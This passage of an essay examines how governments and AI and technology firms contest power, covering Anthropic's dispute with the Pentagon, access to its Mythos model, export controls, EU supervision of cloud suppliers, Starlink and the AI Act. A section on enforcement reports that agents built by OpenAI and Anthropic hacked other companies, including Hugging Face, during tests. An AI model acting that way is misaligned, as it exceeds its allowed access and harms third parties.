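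The case for the department is that elected governments should decide how to fight wars. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Lin's ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that a government unhappy with a model can choose not to buy it. Both sides accept that either may walk away, but they disagree about what the government may do to a company afterwards. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's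 *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

The state prevailed on the original question. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the department as a customer, and the department now buys from companies that did not insist on those limits.

### Which governments get the strongest models

Anthropic had more bargaining power with its next model, Mythos. On 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after Trump's ban, it announced a project to use the model, which it had not made generally available, for defensive cybersecurity. According to the court's order, Anthropic briefed senior American officials first and later gave government partners access. According to news reports cited in the order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies. The government presumably wanted Mythos because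 it had no equally good substitute, even though it was telling the courts that it could not trust Anthropic.

The company decided who got access first. That matters most to governments further down the list, because a country that gets such a model six months late may also find the flaws in its hospitals' software six months late. Companies have also excluded some countries. OpenAI blocked API access to its models from China in July 2024, and Anthropic extended its ban in September 2025 to companies outside China that Chinese owners control. American officials generally welcomed such restrictions, so it is hard to tell how independently the companies acted.

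Microsoft acted more independently in September 2025, when it withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The newspaper also reported that the unit moved the data elsewhere soon after the first article appeared, so the withdrawal probably disrupted its work less than a sudden cut-off would have. People made all these choices, but software enforces some of them, for example by rejecting connections from Chinese addresses.

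### Licences, purchases and seizure

Licensing is one of several ways governments can push back, and it is strongest where the company has customers and bank accounts in the country. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block Musk's social network X, and froze Starlink's local accounts to cover X's unpaid fines. Starlink refused to block X while its accounts were frozen, but complied within days, after Brazil's telecoms regulator made clear that Starlink could lose its licence. Licensing gives a government less leverage over a satellite service if the company has no assets in the country to freeze. Russia never licensed Starlink, yet both the Russian and Ukrainian armies used it in Russian-occupied territory.

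Governments can also use their buying power. The Pentagon did this by dropping Claude, and Poland does it by spreading its military communications over several satellite systems. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, told Reuters that a country wants the best product at the best price in peacetime but duplicates in wartime. Small buyers have less influence. A ministry that provides 0.1% of a cloud company's revenue can't expect the company to rewrite its standard terms.

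Governments can use export rules to restrict what their companies sell abroad. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip, which the company had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. That August the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia had lobbied hard against the restriction, so it influenced the government as well as obeying it.

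Monopoly law is slower. Britain's competition authority spent almost two years investigating the cloud market, and its main recommendation in July 2025 was a further investigation. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the British market, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. An EU law, the Data Act, may help sooner. It requires cloud companies to let customers take their data elsewhere and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. The law would shorten the ministry's 200 days only a little if most of that time went on rewriting the ministry's own software.

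A state's most drastic option is to seize the company. Forethought's argument that a company is unlikely to become a world government relies partly on the state's ability to take it over by force. But even a company's home government faces legal limits. In 1952, during the Korean War, the US Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from running the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorised it.

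Seizing part of an international company can also fail in practice. In September 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker with its headquarters in the Netherlands. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which finished most of the company's chips. Carmakers began to run short of them, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. A European government that took over an American cloud company's local data centres might likewise need software updates from the United States.

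### Supervising critical suppliers and building alternatives

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to plan how they would leave an important technology supplier. It also lets European authorities designate suppliers as critical to the financial system and inspect them. In November 2025 the authorities designated nineteen suppliers, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

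A designated supplier that refuses to provide information or admit inspectors can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with sales of €100 billion a year, that is up to about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over six months. The authorities can't fine a supplier just for ignoring their recommendations. As a last resort, national regulators can tell banks to stop using the supplier, but this threat is hard to believe if the banks have no alternative.

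Britain passed a similar law in 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025. They apply only to suppliers the Treasury designates. When Amazon's servers failed that October, the Treasury had designated none, and the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to ask why. Inspectors might not have spotted the flaw in Amazon's address program, but they could have asked how banks would cope with such a failure. Both sets of rules protect finance, so neither would cover the ministry's benefit system.

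A public alternative would greatly weaken a firm's threat to withdraw service, if the government could build it in time. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein took about six months in 2025 to move more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software, and the ICC decided that autumn to replace Microsoft's office programs with a package from a company owned by the German government. Satellite networks take longer to build. The EU plans one of about 290 satellites for more than €10 billion, but doesn't expect full service before about 2030. A government that wanted its own version of the strongest AI models would also have to catch up with leading companies that kept improving theirs.

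### The Commission's powers over AI models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the company to reduce serious risks, and restrict the model or remove it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first use of these powers in October, after agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other companies. The victims included Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents took the disputed actions, but during tests that people had set up.

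The Commission may not have authority over such tests. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they never meant their agents to leave the laboratory, and the Commission could answer that Hugging Face's servers counted as real-world conditions. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission had not yet fined anyone or restricted a model under these powers.

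Dependence also makes the Commission's power to remove a model from the market less useful. If thousands of European companies relied on one model, removing it would hurt them as well as its maker. A fine would avoid this, but the maker might pay it and change nothing. The Commission's most useful power might be to test models and order specific changes, provided it can hire people who understand the models.

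### Rivals of governments or their instruments

In 2021 the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that the largest technology firms had begun to rival states, because they exercised a kind of sovereignty over digital space and increasingly shaped events outside it. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had argued in 2019 that a state with legal authority over the centre of a global network can spy on others through it or cut them off. By their reasoning, a company at the centre is more a tool its home government can use against others than a rival to that government.

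The Kherson report is the best evidence for Bremmer's argument, since Musk reportedly made the decision himself and American officials could offer Ukraine few explanations. The ICC case supports Farrell and Newman's argument, as would the reported threat over Ukraine's minerals, in which American officials are said to have used a private company's service to pressure the country.

A home government's power over a firm depends largely on whether it has substitutes. Washington could punish Anthropic because three competitors were ready to take over its work. It had more trouble with SpaceX in June 2025, when Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts to orbit. Musk withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already considered whether it amounted to notice of termination. SpaceX had about $22 billion in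 federal contracts, so each side could have badly hurt the other, and neither carried out its threat. SpaceX seems to have bargained with the government as an equal rather than operating by its permission, although only the government could pass laws.

For a foreign government, it may matter little which view is right. Italian officials considering Starlink for secure communications wanted guarantees that nobody could shut them out and that Musk could not read their data. They would need assurances from both Musk and Washington, because his promise would not protect them from an American sanctions order and a treaty might not restrain him. Italian voters could remove neither Musk nor the American government. Bengal's experience with the East India Company showed that a company and a state can govern people from abroad at the same time.

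Musk's reported order in 2022 passed through a senior engineer and the staff who deactivated the terminals, so it still needed some of the "many hands" that Anthropic warns AI could replace. They complied, but some employees were shocked, and three people who knew of the order eventually described it to Reuters. An AI that controlled the coverage map could have carried out the same instruction in seconds, though it might have refused if its makers had trained it to. It might also have kept a record more accurate than anyone's memory, but SpaceX would have owned that record, and Ukraine would have had to ask the company to see it.
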